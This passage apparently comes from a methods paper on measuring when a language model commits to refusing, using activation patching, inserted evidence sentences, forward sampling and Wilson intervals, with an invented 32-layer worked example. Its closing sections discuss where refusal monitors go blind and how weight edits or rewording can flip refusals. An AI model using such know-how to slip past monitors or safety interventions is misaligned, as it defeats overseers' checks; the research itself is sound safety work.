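A steering sweep tests whether steering can change the outcome. To test whether the model still responds to information about the request, the experimenter has to supply evidence against the model's current leaning and vary when it appears.

To test commitment across layers, the experimenter supplies contrary evidence by patching a feature. If the model is about to refuse the question about killing a process, the experimenter replaces its harm feature at layer j with the value from the twin question that the model answers. Each run should contain only one patch, because a second patch at a later layer would overwrite the first.

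The contrary evidence along the text is an inserted sentence that changes the apparent purpose of the request. For the Python question, "The program is mine and has frozen" makes the purpose look innocent, while "The program belongs to a colleague who is still using it" makes it look less innocent. A neutral sentence, such as "The program is about two hundred lines long", is the control. The experimenter inserts one of these sentences after a randomly chosen sentence of the reasoning and lets the model continue. The inserted sentences should be the same length because the interruption itself may have an effect. Xue and colleagues propose a similar control for their letter-counting task, in which they would compare accurate running counts with uninformative text of the same length.

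Let $e_{ij}$ be +1 if run i received evidence for refusal at point j, −1 if it received evidence for compliance, and 0 otherwise. The kernel is the set of weights $k_j$ in

$$G_i = b_{q(i)} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} k_j\,e_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $G_i$ is the refusal margin at the end of run i, $b_{q(i)}$ is the usual margin for that prompt, and the last term is noise (not the tolerance ε). For a reasoning model, $G_i$ has to be a margin over whole answers, estimated from several continuations. The separate baseline for each prompt prevents differences between prompts from appearing as effects of the evidence.

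If the model works like an accumulator with an absorbing bound, the weights should fall to zero once it has committed. But an outcome can also be committed while the weights remain above zero. For example, a sentence with a weight of 0.5 raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 62% at a margin of 0, but only from 1.8% to 2.9% at a margin of −4. In the second case, the sentence still shifts the margin by 0.5, but it changes the outcome too rarely to exceed a tolerance of 5%. The flip rate is therefore the test for commitment, and the kernel tests whether the model resembles an accumulator.

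The kernel doesn't show how the model combines the evidence. Xue and colleagues treat theirs only as a description of how the input affects the answer. They compare the shapes of kernels rather than their heights, because all the weights grow when a model's margins become more extreme.

A low weight near the end may only mean that the model had too few tokens left to respond to the insertion. Letting it reason without a length limit after the insertion reduces this problem. Position itself can also affect the weights, as it did when models gave most weight to the last few letters they were shown. A control from Luo and colleagues would help here. After aligning the clicks to each trial's estimated moment of commitment, they shuffled those moments among the trials and computed the kernel again. If the weights in a language model fall just as sharply after shuffling, the fall is probably due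 to position, not commitment.

A shift in the internal state along the refusal direction needs to be compared with shifts along random directions. In gpt-oss-20b, arguments inserted into the reasoning moved the state along the refusal direction, away from refusal. But according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the state moved as far along about one random direction in five. The changed answers are therefore the only good evidence that the arguments affected refusal.

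### Sampling forward from fixed states

For a reasoning model, the experimenter also needs to know how open the outcome is when nobody intervenes. The starting points should be fixed in advance, for example after every fifth sentence of every chain of thought, whatever its outcome. From each point t, the experimenter samples M continuations and calculates

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{continuation } m \text{ ends in refusal}\right]$$

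Fixing the points in advance avoids the selection on outcomes that makes a readiness potential look like a decision. Merrill and Srivastava's matched honest and deceptive replies are useful for studying turning points, but they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

The number of continuations limits what the experimenter can conclude about a single state. If all 50 continuations end in refusal, the 95% interval for the chance of compliance still reaches 7.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 73 continuations that all end in refusal. Fifty are therefore enough to detect the jumps of 0.3 that Merrill and Srivastava were looking for, but not to establish commitment at one state with a tolerance of 5%.

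If the experimenter uses these samples to find the moment when an outcome settles, they should test that moment on a second set of samples. Otherwise a chance run of identical outcomes will look like commitment. The states on either side of that moment are also good places to insert contrary evidence, because they differ only by the text between them.

### The estimator of the commitment point

A flip rate needs an interval that behaves well near zero. The Wilson interval does, and Kompella and Mahajan used it for their steering results. For an observed rate $\hat f$ in n trials, its limits are

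$$\frac{\hat f + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. An interval based on resampling the data would fail when there are no flips, because every resample would also contain none. This happened with the first gpt-oss result, where Reblitz-Richardson's measure of asymmetry came out at exactly 1 with an interval of zero width.

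Let $L_\pi(l)$ and $U_\pi(l)$ be the lower and upper limits for edit π at layer l. The commitment point then lies between

$$k_{\text{low}} = \min\left\{k : \max_{\pi,\;l\ge k} L_\pi(l)\le\varepsilon\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad k_{\text{high}} = \min\left\{k : \max_{\pi,\;l\ge k} U_\pi(l)\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

For every layer before $k_{\text{low}}$, some edit at that layer or a later one clearly exceeds the tolerance. From $k_{\text{high}}$ onwards, every edit clearly stays within it. If the upper limit for any edit at the last layer exceeds the tolerance, then $k_{\text{high}}$ doesn't exist and the data haven't established commitment anywhere before the output. The same formulas also apply to token positions.

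When the experimenter tests many edits, $k_{\text{low}}$ needs a correction for the number of tests, because with enough tests at least one lower limit will probably exceed the tolerance by chance. The upper end needs no correction, because every edit has to pass, and a single edit that really exceeds the tolerance will usually make the claim fail.

It helps to work out how many prompts are needed before running anything. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* couldn't resolve one comparison with 42 pairs and estimated that it would need about 140. More data doesn't always help, though. For Llama, Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that one ratio had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The ratio's denominator was an effect measured on prompts the model already refused almost every time, so no practical number of additional prompts would have narrowed the interval enough.

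Once the estimate is fixed, the last check is to repeat the test on new families of prompts. If the first set consisted of programming questions with violent verbs, the second might contain questions about historical crimes or medicines.

### An invented example with 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers and an experimenter has 200 matched pairs of harmless borderline prompts. In each pair, the model refuses one prompt and answers the other. The experimenter edits the run on the answered prompt and counts how often the answer becomes a refusal. Assume that unedited runs repeat exactly, that edited replies remain coherent, and that random directions of the same size change almost nothing. The tolerance is 5%.

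A linear probe predicts the outcome on new topics from layer 10 onwards, and the logit lens does so from layer 24. The edits give these results:

| Edit | Layer | Outcomes changed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along the harm direction | 8 | 90% | 85.1–93.4% |
| Steering along the harm direction | 12 | 85% | 79.4–89.3% |
| Steering along the harm direction | 16 | 50% | 43.1–56.9% |
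| Steering along the harm direction | 20 | 12% | 8.2–17.2% |
| Steering along the harm direction | 24 | 4% | 2.0–7.7% |
| Halving the output of late attention | 28 | 30% | 24.1–36.7% |

For the narrow class, which contains only steering along the harm direction, the lower limit at layer 20 is 8.2%, or 7.3% after correcting for testing five layers. Both figures are above the tolerance, so the model has not committed by layer 20.

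At layer 24, the observed rate of 4% is below the tolerance, and it would be tempting to put the commitment point there. But 4% of 200 is only 8 flips. With n = 200, the Wilson formula gives

$$\frac{0.0400 + 0.0096 \pm 0.0288}{1.0192} = 0.0204 \text{ to } 0.0769$$

A true flip rate of 7% would be compatible with this result, so the experiment does not establish commitment at layer 24. With 200 pairs, the experimenter would have needed to see at most 3 flips, which gives an upper limit of 4.3%. If the rate stayed at exactly 4%, it would take about 1,825 pairs to bring the upper limit down to 5%. Steering also has to fail at layers 25 to 32, which the experimenter hasn't tested. For the narrow class, the experiment therefore places the commitment point no earlier than layer 21 but does not establish the latest layer at which it could occur.

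If the class also includes the late attention edit, the commitment point is no earlier than layer 29, however little effect harm steering has by then. That edit changes 30% of outcomes at layer 28, and the lower limit of its interval is far above 5%. Commitment at a layer requires every permitted edit at that layer or later to fail, so this result rules out commitment at layer 28 or any earlier layer.

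The two results are compatible. By layer 24, the harm direction may have little effect on later layers because earlier layers have already converted it into something else. Halving the output of the attention part at layer 28 still changes the balance between refusing and answering, without involving the harm direction. The effects of harm steering and late attention edits differed in much the same way in Sarvam-30B.

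An experimenter could exclude halving attention on the grounds that it isn't a natural edit. That would be legitimate if decided in advance, but excluding it after seeing the 30% would be fitting the class of edits to the desired result. It also wouldn't make the model's answers any harder to change.

All these edits turn answers into refusals, so the example measures only how long the model can still switch from answering to refusing. Studying its refusals would require a separate table of edits that turn refusals into answers.

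### Placing a monitor or a safety intervention

A probe at layer 10 could predict most refusals less than a third of the way through the pass, which is encouraging for someone building a monitor. But it couldn't detect anything that changed the outcome in the next 22 layers. The edit at layer 28 shows that such changes are possible, though not that they happen in ordinary use. To find out whether they do, the builder would have to compare the layer-10 prediction with the final answer over many normal conversations, and perhaps add another probe near the output if the two often disagree.

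For a reasoning model, even a perfect reading at the last layer may come too early, because the chain of thought can still lead to either refusal or compliance. Forward sampling would show how often both outcomes remain possible, and at what point in the text a monitor's prediction becomes reliable.

In the example, steering along the harm direction to make refusals more reliable works best at the earliest layers tested. Steering at the layer where the lens first shows a refusal changes only 4% of outcomes, so that layer would be a poor choice. The attention edit is another option, though the table doesn't show whether it works on the prompts that early steering misses.

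The flip rates don't measure how useful either intervention would be. Every prompt in the example is harmless, so a model that switched to refusing 90% of them would have become worse. The designer would have to measure what share of harmful requests the edit stops and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Estimating the second rate precisely takes a large sample. In Sarvam-30B, steering blocked 4% of harmless requests, with an interval from 1% to 13%.

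A commitment point also gives no guarantee against an attacker. It holds only for edits in the stated class, and a person with access to the model's weights can make other edits. A user who rewords a request starts a new computation at the first layer, before the model has committed to refusing or complying.
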